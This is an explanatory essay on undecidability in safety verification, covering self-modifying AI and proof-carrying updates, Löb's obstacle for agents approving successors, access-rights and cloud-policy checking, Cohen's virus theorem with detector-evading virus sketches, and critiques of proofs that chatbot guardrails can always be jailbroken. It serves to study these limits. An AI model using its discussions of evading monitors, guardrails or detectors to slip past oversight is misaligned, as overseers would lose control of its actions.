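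The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence describing a complete record of a run that halts. The record is a grid of times and tape cells whose first row is M's starting position, whose later rows follow M's rules, and whose last row is a halting state. A finite structure satisfying the sentence exists exactly when M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. If an algorithm could list every sentence that is true in all finite structures, we could solve the halting problem by running M and watching the list at the same time until either M halted or the negation appeared.

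Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite configuration of an AI system and its hardware as a structure. He grants that an exhaustive search can check any one configuration. But he argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee covering every configuration it might turn itself into, and that Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that could provide this guarantee.

The theorem covers all sentences as well as all finite structures, but a designer usually has one specification in mind. Consider the sentence "if the objects stand in a strict order, one of them is the greatest". It is false for the whole numbers, which go on forever, but true in every non-empty finite structure. If you start with any object in a finite structure and keep moving to a greater one, you must eventually stop, and the object you stop at is the greatest. This proof covers finite structures of every size. The proof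 that the judge filter never passes on a rejected output also covers every size, because it makes no assumption about the network behind the filter.

The theorem also requires structures of unlimited size. A machine whose memory can't grow has only finitely many configurations, so checking all of them is decidable, though probably intractable. Gumbau Mezquita is right that a certificate for one configuration may not apply to the next, but that doesn't rule out a certificate that covers them all.

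He then derives a trilemma for finite systems: no verification method can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Agarwal had reached a similar conclusion for open-ended inputs. The trilemma for a single finite system rests on the claim that the worst cases are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no polynomial-time solution, though nobody has proved it. The paper claims that this assumption would rule out every procedure faster than exponential. In fact it would rule out only polynomial-time procedures, but that is enough for the trilemma.

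The paper itself notes that not every specification is hard, even though the worst cases are. Its example of intractability is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to search. But a program can keep every game legal without searching them, by refusing illegal moves. The trilemma applies to a method that must handle every specification in a rich logic, and a designer may need only a few specifications, each as easy to enforce as the legality of a chess move.

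### Whether safety survives an update

Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about self-modification, which he models as an update rule, an algorithm that takes the text of a program and returns the text of its next version. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the update leaves its status, safe or unsafe, unchanged, provided three conditions hold. The update's effect must depend only on what the program computes, at least one safe program must become unsafe, and a program that never answers anything must count as unsafe and remain so. These conditions make "keeps its status" a non-trivial semantic property, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

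The theorem is correct, but he draws two conclusions that don't follow from it. One is that no algorithm can tell whether a program's next version will be safe, even when we know the current one is.

His own example is a counterexample to this. In it, "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and the update keeps the program's answer to input 0 and deletes all the others. No program is safe after this update, so if we know a program is safe now, we also know its next version won't be. The question is undecidable here only because we may not know whether the program was safe before the update.

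Other update rules do behave as he describes. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always gives an answer and never answers "launch", and the update replaces every answer of 7 with "launch". A safe program then stays safe exactly when it never answers 7. No algorithm can decide that for all safe programs, but this result depends on a badly chosen update rule.

His other conclusion is that persistent safety can be certified only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, which he calls narrow AI. Take a program that starts by doubling its input n, and an update that adds 2n to its answer. Successive versions output 2n, 4n, 6n and so on. The program never stops changing, but we can prove in one line that it never gives an odd answer. (To meet the theorem's conditions, let the update also add 1 to the answers of any program that answers 2 to input 0. This program answers 0 there,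 so it is unaffected.)

A multiplying program isn't general intelligence, as he might reply, but he would then have to explain why general intelligence requires updates that could destroy its safety. He accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of harmless changes, but says that this limits the system's capacity for self-improvement. How much it does so depends on facts about AI systems that can't be derived from the theorem.

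His warnings about testing are more useful. Suppose version t must pass tests on the inputs from 0 to t. Each version could answer those inputs correctly and all larger ones wrongly, so every version would get a perfect score and still be unsafe. A new version may also start work before anyone has finished checking it, unless the system waits for the result.

He also doesn't think a second AI can solve the problem by supervising the first. In his view, a supervisor that sees only a sample of behaviour will miss violations, and one powerful enough to avoid this would be a self-modifying general AI that needs its own supervisor. However, a supervisor doesn't have to predict behaviour from a sample if the system supplies a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, and the program that does it can be small and never has to modify itself.

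### Updates that carry a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, to run code from strangers. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who supplies a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. Producing the proof is the hard part, and the supplier does it. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the program at full speed with no further checks. Their test programs were packet filters, which select network messages, and loading and checking each proof took between one and three milliseconds.

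The same arrangement works for a system that modifies itself:

```
Update:  1. the system proposes a new version and a proof that it is safe
         2. a fixed checker examines the proof
         3. if the proof is valid, install the new version; if not, keep the old one
```

If the original version is safe and the proof system is sound, every later version is safe too, because it is either the same as the one before or comes with a valid proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about updates doesn't apply, because this update rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. An algorithm can always check a finished proof correctly, although he objects, in discussing proof-carrying code, that rechecking carries "no general guarantee of correctness". But there is no guarantee that a safe and useful update has a proof, or that the system will find it. He is right that the system would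 have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes. It then searches systematically for a proof that some rewrite would increase expected utility. The proof must also show that adopting the rewrite now is better than searching for another one. Schmidhuber's later history of AI, *2006* (2007), notes that the machine may even delete its proof searcher if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile.

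The machine's safety depends on its utility function, since a rewrite can be provably useful for a bad goal. It also depends on the axioms, because a proof guarantees little if they describe the hardware incorrectly. Most improvements to today's learning systems come from trial and error, without advance proof that they will help, so a machine that required such proof might never change.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

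In proof-carrying code, the checker is separate from the programs it checks. A system that may replace its own checker has to reason about whether proofs in general can be trusted, and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 applies to that reasoning.

Let T be a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Since a machine can check T's proofs, we can write sentences in T about what T proves. Löb's theorem says that T proves "if T proves S, then S" only for sentences S that T already proves.

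The proof uses a sentence K that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves K, then S".

1. Suppose T proves K. Then T also proves that T proves K, because a machine can verify the proof. Together these give a proof of S.
2. T is strong enough to carry out step 1 itself, so T proves "if T proves K, then T proves S".
3. We assumed that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if T proves K, then S", which is equivalent to K.
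4. So T proves K, and by step 1 it proves S.

If S is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, it follows that a consistent T can't prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If it could, it would in effect be proving its own consistency, which Gödel had shown to be impossible.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) derived a problem for AI from this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They studied agents that approve building successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. Such an agent might then consider building a faster successor that follows the same rule.

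The agent knows that its successor will act only on a proof in T that the action is safe. To approve the successor, it must get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves that step only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that everything its successor might do is safe, which defeats much of the purpose of building a successor.

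This obstacle is more troubling than the unprovable programs built from the halting problem. Engineers have little reason to want those contrived programs, but a faster copy of itself is one of the first things a self-improving agent might build. People who accept that T is sound can conclude that the successor will be safe, but the agent can't conclude this using T alone.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. If the basic system is T₀, then T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that what T₀ proves is true. An agent using T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, an agent using T₂ can approve one that uses T₁, and so on. Each generation can prove less than its parent, and the chain ends at T₀. This is a serious drawback for a system meant to improve itself indefinitely. But a step counter of the kind Melo and colleagues propose also limits the number of rewrites.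 If the limit is 1,000, the designers can start with T₁₀₀₀, which is sound as long as T₀ is.

Another way is to keep the checker fixed. The system then has to prove only that each new version's own actions are safe, including that they won't tamper with the checker, because any later update must pass the same check. The system never has to vouch for T, because the designers do. But it can't improve the checker or the logic the checker uses.

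Agents could also accept a successor on strong evidence rather than proof, as people do when they hand over a job, but errors may then accumulate. If each update has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an undetected fault, the chance that 1,000 updates introduce none is about 37%.

### Safe, trusted and general

People can vouch for a system that can't vouch for itself. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, build an impossibility result on this difference. They consider a system A that answers questions or outputs "don't know", and define three properties:

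- A is **safe** if it never makes a false claim.
- A is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
- A is an **AGI**, an artificial general intelligence, if it has a non-zero chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system has all three. In the simplest case, A always finishes and has to say whether programs halt. Consider this program:

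```
G:  if A outputs "halts" when given G, loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

If A outputs "halts", G loops forever, so A's answer is false. A safe system therefore never gives that answer, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that G stops. But a safe A can only output "don't know". It fails on a problem that a human can solve, so by definition it isn't an AGI.

Adding "A is safe" to A's own assumptions wouldn't help. If A used that assumption to conclude that G stops, and answered "halts", G would loop and the assumption would be false. Developers could build a new system that handles G correctly, but it would fail on another program, as with stronger proof systems.

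Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to time limits. For any limit T, there is a program that a human can prove in a few lines won't halt within T steps, but A must output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. They also relax the requirement that A never be wrong. Even if A always finishes and any probability it gives need only be within 0.25 of the true value, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains.

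The argument depends largely on its definition of AGI. Suppose we replace A in the program with a mathematician, Anna, who never makes a false claim and whom everyone trusts. G now queries Anna about whether G halts, and loops if she answers "halts". Anna can't give the right answer, though her colleagues can prove it. By the paper's definition, then, Anna doesn't have general intelligence. The paper says it isn't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and the example supports this, because anyone can be unable to answer a question about their own answer.

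Trust has a similarly odd role. If people stop trusting A, they lose their proof that G halts, so G no longer counts against A being an AGI, even though A hasn't changed and still outputs "don't know".

"Safe" here also means only that A makes no false claims. By this definition, a system that answered every question correctly and then deleted the user's files would be safe. The failure that the theorem predicts is that A reports that it cannot answer a question about one program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that practical notions of safety and trust may differ from theirs, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

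They suggest, though, that programs that call the AI may not be far-fetched once such systems are in general use. Developers may well ask a model to check software that calls the same model. But the software would defeat the check only if it did the opposite of what the model predicted, and developers ordinarily have no reason to write software that does this. If some program did, a different checker that trusted A could solve the problem in the same few lines as a human.

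## Access rights and computer viruses: two security problems proved undecidable

Attackers do have a reason to write programs that defeat a checker, so computer security is a demanding test of whether undecidability makes a problem hopeless. Researchers proved two of the field's central problems undecidable, one in 1976 and the other in the 1980s, and engineers have worked on both ever since.

### The access matrix

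A computer with several users has to keep track of who may do what to which file. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models this as a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. To change the table, a command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of steps, with no loops. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object.

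In one of their examples, a process called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, which makes Sam their owner. Sam then lets another process, Joe, execute Code and read Data:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | own | own |
| **Joe** | execute | read |

Before sharing a file, an owner would like to know where the right might end up. Harrison and colleagues call this the safety problem: from a given starting table, can any sequence of commands enter a given right in a cell that didn't contain it? (Since owners can always share their own files, the test is useful only after removing the people the owner trusts from the table.)

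To prove that no algorithm solves this problem for every system, they built a Turing machine out of access rights. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which puts them in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, and it belongs to the subject at the position of the reading head. In this table, the tape contains W, X, Y and Z, and the head is at the second cell in state q:

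| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s₁** | W | own | | |
| **s₂** | | X, q | own | |
| **s₃** | | | Y | own |
| **s₄** | | | | Z, end |

Each rule of the machine becomes a command. For example, the rule "in state q, reading X, write Y, move left and switch to state p" becomes a command that checks that s₁ owns s₂ and that s₂ has the rights q and X over itself. The command then replaces X with Y, deletes q, and gives s₁ the right p over itself. When the head moves past the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject. The machine reaches its final state exactly when a command grants the right that stands for that state, so an algorithm for the safety problem would solve the halting problem.

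If the commands simulate a universal Turing machine, the problem is undecidable even for one fixed set of commands, with only the starting table varying. The 2021 containment proof has the same form, with one fixed program and varying inputs.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that this result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would simply have to consider restricted or individual cases. They compared it to a problem about programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings, but one test recognises many unambiguous grammars, and most programming languages have a grammar that passes it. They wanted a similar test for access rights but thought finding one would be very difficult.

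### Restrictions that make leaks predictable

They did find an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one step. It works because there is a limit on how long the shortest leak can be. Tripunitara and Li later corrected the proof, which relied on the false assumption that deleting rights never matters. The case has little practical use because even Sam's command for creating a file takes two steps, one to create it and one to make Sam its owner.

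Forbidding commands that create anything also makes the problem decidable, because the table then has finitely many possible states. But this restricted problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is probably intractable in the worst case.

The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a better restriction from the same year, a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder whose security is decidable in time proportional to its size. Their take-grant model represents subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows between them. If Ann has the right "take" over Bob, she can acquire any right he has. If she has "grant" over him, she can give him any right she has. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights.

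Rights can even pass against the direction of an arrow. Suppose Ann has "take" over Bob, and she can read a file that he can't. Bob creates a new object, over which he has both "take" and "grant". Ann takes the "grant" right over this object from Bob and uses it to give the object her right to read the file. Bob then takes that read right from the object.

If all the points are subjects and may cooperate, a subject can therefore obtain a right exactly when a path of "take" and "grant" arrows, pointing in any direction, connects it to a subject that already has that right. Checking for such a path takes linear time, even though subjects can create objects without limit. Passive objects such as files complicate the condition, but checking it still takes linear time. The model avoids undecidability because its few rules are fixed, so nobody can use them to program a Turing machine.

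The safety problem is decidable for a well-known scheme by Graham and Denning in which owners can share their files as they please. An algorithm solves it in time that grows with the cube of the input's size. Some security researchers came to believe, wrongly, that the problem is undecidable in every scheme that allows such sharing.

### Cloud access policies

Companies that rent storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, write policies that allow or deny requests. A mistake in a policy can expose private files to the whole internet. Amazon checks policies with a tool called Zelkova, which turns each policy into a logical formula.

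Suppose one statement allows anyone on the office network to read a set of files and another denies contractors. A request then succeeds if it satisfies this formula:

> on the office network AND NOT a contractor

To find out whether anyone but an employee can read the files, the tool adds "AND NOT an employee" to the formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Here it would find a visitor on the office network. If the company then denies visitors access, and there are no other roles, the solver proves that nobody but an employee can read the files. The AWS Security Blog describes a real check of this kind, in which the owner of a public storage bucket adds a "Deny" statement and Zelkova proves that the new policy is less permissive than a reference policy.

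Amazon's policies can contain wildcards, which stand for any text and make these checks PSPACE-hard. Zelkova therefore runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. If no solver finishes in time, it treats the bucket as public. This keeps the checker sound, but it can lock out people who should have access.

Someone also has to decide what "public" means. According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024), one of Zelkova's conditions for "public" is that the policy allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. The solver can prove that a policy stays below that number, but it can't prove that the number is the right one.

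Amazon later designed a policy language, Cedar, with this kind of analysis in mind. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Amazon, describe in *Cedar* what they left out to make that analysis possible. Cedar has no general loops, its policies can't change data, and it allows multiplication only by a constant. Cedar denies every request that no policy permits, and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it.

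Their example is a to-do-list application with two policies. One lets all users create lists and see the lists they own, and the other forbids interns from creating lists. Suppose a developer tries to merge these into one policy without changing what users can do. The analysis finds a request that the old and new versions handle differently, because an intern can no longer see his own lists. In their experiments, such questions took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to encode and solve.

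The translation from Cedar to logic is sound, complete and decidable, so a checker for Cedar can always finish with a correct answer, which no checker can do for arbitrary programs. Cedar can't express most programs, but it doesn't need to, because it is only used to answer yes or no to a request.

The guarantee still depends on some conditions. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error when evaluated, so a faulty prohibition could let through a request it was meant to block. A separate validator catches most such errors in advance, but developers can choose not to use it. Cutler and colleagues proved their claims about a mathematical model of Cedar and found several bugs in the process. They compared the working software with the model by random testing rather than proof.

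Amazon calls such solvers more than a billion times a day to check code, hardware and customers' policies, according to Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports about a billion calls a day to one solver, cvc5. The first figure comes from Amazon, and the second from a page promoting a partnership with Amazon. Neither figure measures how many leaks the solvers prevented.

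A user in Cedar can be an AI agent. If the agent can make payments only through a service that checks them against Cedar policies, a policy can forbid any payment above €500. The analysis can then prove that no combination of policies permits a larger payment, whatever model controls the agent. But it can't determine whether a €400 payment is going to a fraudster.

Amazon also uses cvc5 in a feature that checks natural-language content, such as the text an AI model produces, against an organisation's policies. It recently began using the solver in Kiro, a programming environment built around AI agents. Natural-language input must first be translated into logic, and the solver's proof doesn't cover errors in that translation.

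Zelkova and Cedar determine what the present policies allow, so neither fully answers the question Harrison and colleagues asked in 1976, which was about every table that future commands could produce. Amazon handles this by repeating the analysis when a policy changes. But some guarantees last longer. In Cedar, prohibitions override permissions, so a rule that interns can't create lists holds no matter how users share their lists, as long as the rule stays in place and the application correctly records who is an intern.

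### Cohen's virus theorem

Access rules don't stop a program from misusing its user's legitimate rights, and computer viruses exploit this. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen 1987, first presented in 1984) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered. When someone runs an infected program, the virus acts with that person's rights and can infect their files too.

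Cohen tested this on a Unix system in 1983 with permission. In each of five attacks he obtained all system rights in under an hour, without exploiting any software flaw. He later built a virus for a computer with military-style security levels, and it spread from a lower level to a higher one without breaking the system's rules.

He also proved that no program can always correctly tell viruses from other programs. For any proposed detector D, an attacker can write this program:

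```
CV:  if D outputs "virus" when given CV, do nothing
     otherwise, infect another program
```

If D outputs "virus", CV infects nothing and so isn't one. If D outputs anything else, CV is a virus that D has missed.

D must be wrong about CV, but its designers can choose the less harmful mistake. If D labels CV a virus, users lose a program that would have done nothing. Cohen suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses to catch many viruses.

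He also pointed out that each virus can be caught by some detector, but no single detector can catch them all. His sample virus begins with the line 1234567, so a scanner can catch it by looking for that line. An attacker who knows this can change the line to 123456.

Watching what programs do, rather than reading their code, doesn't fully solve the problem either. A monitor can detect one program modifying another, but software installers do this routinely. Even a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run) counts as a virus under Cohen's definition if it compiles a new version of itself. Cohen argues that exact detection by behaviour is also undecidable, but the practical difficulty he describes is defining which uses of a system are legitimate, which is a problem of specification.

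### Viruses that change their form

In Cohen's proof, the attacker writes a different program for each detector. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) sets this beside a second classic result, the existence of undetectable viruses. David Chess and Steve White showed in 2000 that an attacker could write a single virus, without knowing which detector it would meet, that no detector can identify without error. In simplified form, each copy contains a subroutine C and works as follows:

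```
if C outputs "virus" when given this copy, stop
otherwise, infect another program with a new copy,
           in which a random program replaces C
```

For any detector D, there is a possible copy in which C is D. If D classifies this copy as a virus, the copy stops, so D has raised a false alarm. If D classifies it as harmless, it spreads, so D has missed a virus.

The virus is an infinite family of programs, and different detectors can fail on different members. No single program could defeat every detector. A detector that flags every program with this outline would catch the whole family, and its false alarms would be copies that never spread, which nobody needs.

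These viruses can contain subroutines of any length. Spinellis showed in 2003 that exact detection can be intractable even for a known virus of limited length, because the virus can mutate. If the virus never changes, a scanner can find it in at most N + M steps, where N is the length of the program and M the length of the virus.

His proof hides a logic puzzle in the mutations. Take a formula with several true-or-false variables, such as "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", and ask whether any values make it true. This is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Spinellis's virus carries a counter whose binary digits give the values of the variables. Each generation tries one set of values, records whether any so far has made the formula true, and adds 1 to the counter:

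| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Record after this generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

We can now ask a detector whether the original virus can ever mutate into a copy with the counter at 4 and the record "true". The answer is yes exactly when the formula has a solution, so a detector that always answered quickly and correctly would also be a fast method for satisfiability. With 100 variables, it would have to do this despite there being 2¹⁰⁰ generations to consider. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

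Spinellis then describes a "good-enough" detector that gets around his theorem. It ignores the counter and the record, and flags anything that contains the virus's replicating function. It runs in linear time and catches every mutation of this virus. It also flags some copies that the virus could never produce, but few users would mind these false positives.

He worried about viruses that rewrite almost all of their code and leave only short fixed sequences for a scanner to find. He noted that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music is likely to contain any given 4-byte pattern. If the bytes were random, the pattern would appear about four times on average, while an 8-byte pattern would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at all. Longer patterns therefore cause fewer false alarms, but they are also easier for a mutation to break.

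### What defenders did

Antivirus companies collected patterns, called signatures, from known viruses and regularly sent new ones to their customers. Attackers responded by encrypting viruses with changing keys, and then by rewriting the code in each copy. To speed up the defense, IBM researchers built a prototype that, within minutes of a new virus's discovery, could derive and distribute the data needed to detect it.

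Another defence is to record a checksum, a short number computed from a program's contents, while the program is known to be clean. If a virus later modifies the program, the checksum no longer matches. Code signing extends this check to new software. The publisher attaches a cryptographic signature, and the computer can refuse to run a program whose signature is missing or doesn't match. Neither method has to determine what a program will do, so Cohen's theorem doesn't apply. But a publisher may sign a harmful program, and a signed program may run harmful instructions from an unsigned document.

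Cohen considered isolation the only provably safe policy, but thought it unacceptable for people who want to benefit from each other's work. Partial isolation has proved more useful than his view suggests. Modern phones ordinarily prevent one app from modifying another app's code, so a virus in Cohen's sense has nothing to infect, and the phone doesn't have to recognise viruses. A malicious app can still steal any data the user lets it read.

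Detection rates from laboratory tests can be misleading. Suppose a scanner catches 99.9% of malicious files in a test and wrongly flags 1 harmless file in 10,000. On a computer with 500,000 harmless files, it would raise 50 false alarms. The 99.9% applies only to viruses like those in the test, and an attacker can buy the scanner and modify a new virus until the scanner no longer detects it.

### What the theorem predicted

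Cohen's theorem correctly implied that nobody would build a perfect virus detector. The need for endless updates is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it alone. A computer that runs only programs on an approved list needs no update when a new virus appears, although it needs one for every new program its owner wants. Antivirus companies instead chose to allow unknown programs unless something looks wrong, and attackers keep writing new viruses, so the companies have to keep updating their detectors, as developers of chatbot filters do.

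Cohen's theorem can't be used to predict how often detectors will fail or how much damage the failures will do. It would hold whether viruses made shared computers useless or were only a manageable problem. Cohen himself thought that viruses and defences might coexist, with each virus able to damage only part of a system, but he also warned that a virus could stop most of the world's computers for a significant time.

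That warning points to a weakness in any defence that depends on updates, since someone has to notice the attack first. Cohen describes a virus that spreads without visible effects until a set date and then traps every infected computer in an endless loop. If nobody discovers it before that date, a signature comes too late for those machines. Updating is a reasonable strategy when the first victims' losses are limited and others have time to protect themselves, but much less reasonable when the first failure could be catastrophic.

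## The proof that no finite set of guardrails is secure

Chatbot developers also face attackers who keep adapting. Developers surround a model with guardrails, which are rules, filters or classifiers that block forbidden requests or outputs. Users keep finding prompts that get past them, called jailbreaks. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every jailbreak.

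The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the agency. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

### Chaitin's version of incompleteness

A one-line program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints a million random digits usually can't be much shorter than the digits themselves. The length of the shortest program that prints a text is called the text's Kolmogorov complexity. Chaitin showed that for any sound proof system there is a number n such that the system can't prove, for any particular text, that its complexity is greater than n.

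To see why, consider a program S that searches for such a proof:

```
S:  go through all texts x and all possible proofs
    if one proves "every program that prints x is longer than n",
    print x and stop
```

Suppose S takes up 10,000 bits apart from the number n, and n is 20,000, which takes another 15 bits. If S found a proof that some text x can only be printed by a program of more than 20,000 bits, it would print x. But S is a program of only 10,015 bits, so the proved statement would be false. A sound system proves nothing false, so S never finds such a proof.

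Yet the statement is true of almost every text. Only finitely many programs are 20,000 bits or shorter, and each prints at most one text, so all but finitely many texts need a longer program.

### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev starts from an organisation's policy and the set of prompts that it "deems unacceptable and blocks". He also assumes a checker, which takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. His argument then goes as follows:

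1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one gives a longer one.
2. For any n, only finitely many programs have length n or less. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, every program that prints x is longer than n.
3. Write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It prints the first x for which the checker accepts a proof that every program printing x is longer than n.
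4. If n is large enough, this program is itself shorter than n, so it can never print such an x.
5. Some forbidden prompts therefore have this property although the checker can't confirm it.

The proof applies Chaitin's theorem to forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy" and make the AI system release forbidden information.

### From program length to jailbreaks

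The conclusion doesn't follow, because the statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs. A guardrail has to determine whether the policy forbids a prompt, which doesn't depend on the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt. Earlier in the paper, Vassilev's example of a statement for the checker is that "x is an adversarial prompt" the policy deems unacceptable. An unprovable statement of that kind would at least be relevant, but the proof doesn't produce one.

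Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". All five steps of the proof apply to it. Yet a filter that searches for the word blocks every forbidden prompt, including those whose complexity no checker can establish. The policy is a poor one because it also forbids harmless questions about the Second World War that contain the word, but the theorem is meant to cover any policy.

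Step 3 also has a flaw. To go through the forbidden prompts, the program needs a way to tell which prompts are forbidden, and that method could itself serve as a perfect guardrail. This is easy to fix by having the program search through all texts, as Chaitin's does. But then the proof no longer uses the policy, so it works equally well for prompts on any subject, such as the weather.

Even an unprovable statement of the right kind would lead to a jailbreak only if the guardrail admitted every prompt it couldn't prove was forbidden. It could instead admit only prompts it can prove are permitted. A help desk that accepts 50 fixed questions works this way, and a filter that refuses everything never lets a forbidden prompt through. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a paper on attacks spread over several prompts, counts a defender that always refuses as having zero failures, so it looks for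 the most helpful defender that never fails. Any proof that guardrails must fail needs a similar premise about how useful they must be.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a more careful result. For a model that can produce any text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every sound guard, meaning one that blocks all forbidden outputs, also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. If it blocked only finitely many, say 12, its designers could list those 12 as exceptions, and the guard would then decide the policy, which is impossible. A sound guard for an undecidable policy therefore makes the model less useful, by an amount that depends on whether anyone wants the blocked outputs.

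Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, also uses complexity to conclude that verifiers miss compliant cases. He argues that a fixed sound verifier can't certify policy-compliant behaviour whose complexity exceeds some threshold. This is too strong without a condition on the policy. If the policy requires a number to be even, for example, a verifier can certify every compliant number, however complex, by reading its last digit. But his recommendation that systems supply a proof for each case, as in proof-carrying code, is sensible.

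Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of Vassilev's proof. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated its conclusion as established. The preprint's abstract said that the result extends Gödel's theorem to AI, but the abstract in the magazine leaves this out.

### Prompts of limited length

Real models have a limited context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a separate theorem for this case, with nearly the same proof, but the theorem doesn't hold for every checker.

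Vassilev's proof has two cases. In one, each forbidden prompt x has a program of length n or less that prints it, so the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n" is always false. Vassilev writes that this case satisfies the theorem because the checker accepts no proof of the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm. This one is false, and a checker is supposed to reject false statements.

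In the other case, some forbidden prompt needs a program longer than n, and the earlier argument applies if the search program is shorter than n. The search program must contain the checker, so n must be larger than the checker. We can always choose such an n when there are infinitely many prompts, but with finitely many, n has to stay below the complexity of the most complex prompt, and the checker may be larger than that. For example, a checker could contain a table that lists, for every possible prompt, the length of the shortest program that prints it. This checker could confirm every true statement of the kind Vassilev uses, but the search program containing it would be far too long to cause a contradiction.

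Nobody could build that table, and Vassilev himself says that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every prompt that fits in a real context window. That shortage limits only methods that test prompts one by one. He also points out that there are far fewer guardrails than possible attacks, but a single rule, such as a ban on a word, can cover any number of prompts.

Vassilev's paper is more persuasive in the informal discussion before the theorems. Guardrails have to judge what a prompt means, and language is ambiguous. A request to show how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If all three type the same words, a filter that sees only the words must treat them alike, however much computing power it has. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, and evidence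 like this supports his practical conclusion much better than the theorem does.

### Judging outputs by their meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already studied rules about meaning. They distinguish syntactic rules, such as a ban on listed words, from semantic ones, such as a ban on instructions for crimes. When a model writes a program, enforcing a semantic rule requires determining what the program would do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, as Agarwal does, that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real, bounded systems.

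They therefore prove another result for outputs of bounded length. It assumes that the model can apply any text transformation the user describes. It also assumes that an encoded text counts as forbidden if the original is forbidden and the recipient can decode it.

For any permitted output A and any forbidden output B, some reversible transformation turns B into A. If the user might know how to reverse it, A might be an encoding of B, so the filter has to block A as well. The same is true of every permitted output, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

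The proof is valid, but it treats an output as forbidden whenever some user might be able to decode it into something forbidden. A code that turns a particular set of dangerous instructions into a particular bread recipe would have to be designed for those two texts. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers often don't know which outputs are permitted and would have to use general-purpose transformations. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* avoids the problem by defining a policy as a fixed set of texts and dealing separately with what the recipient can do with them.

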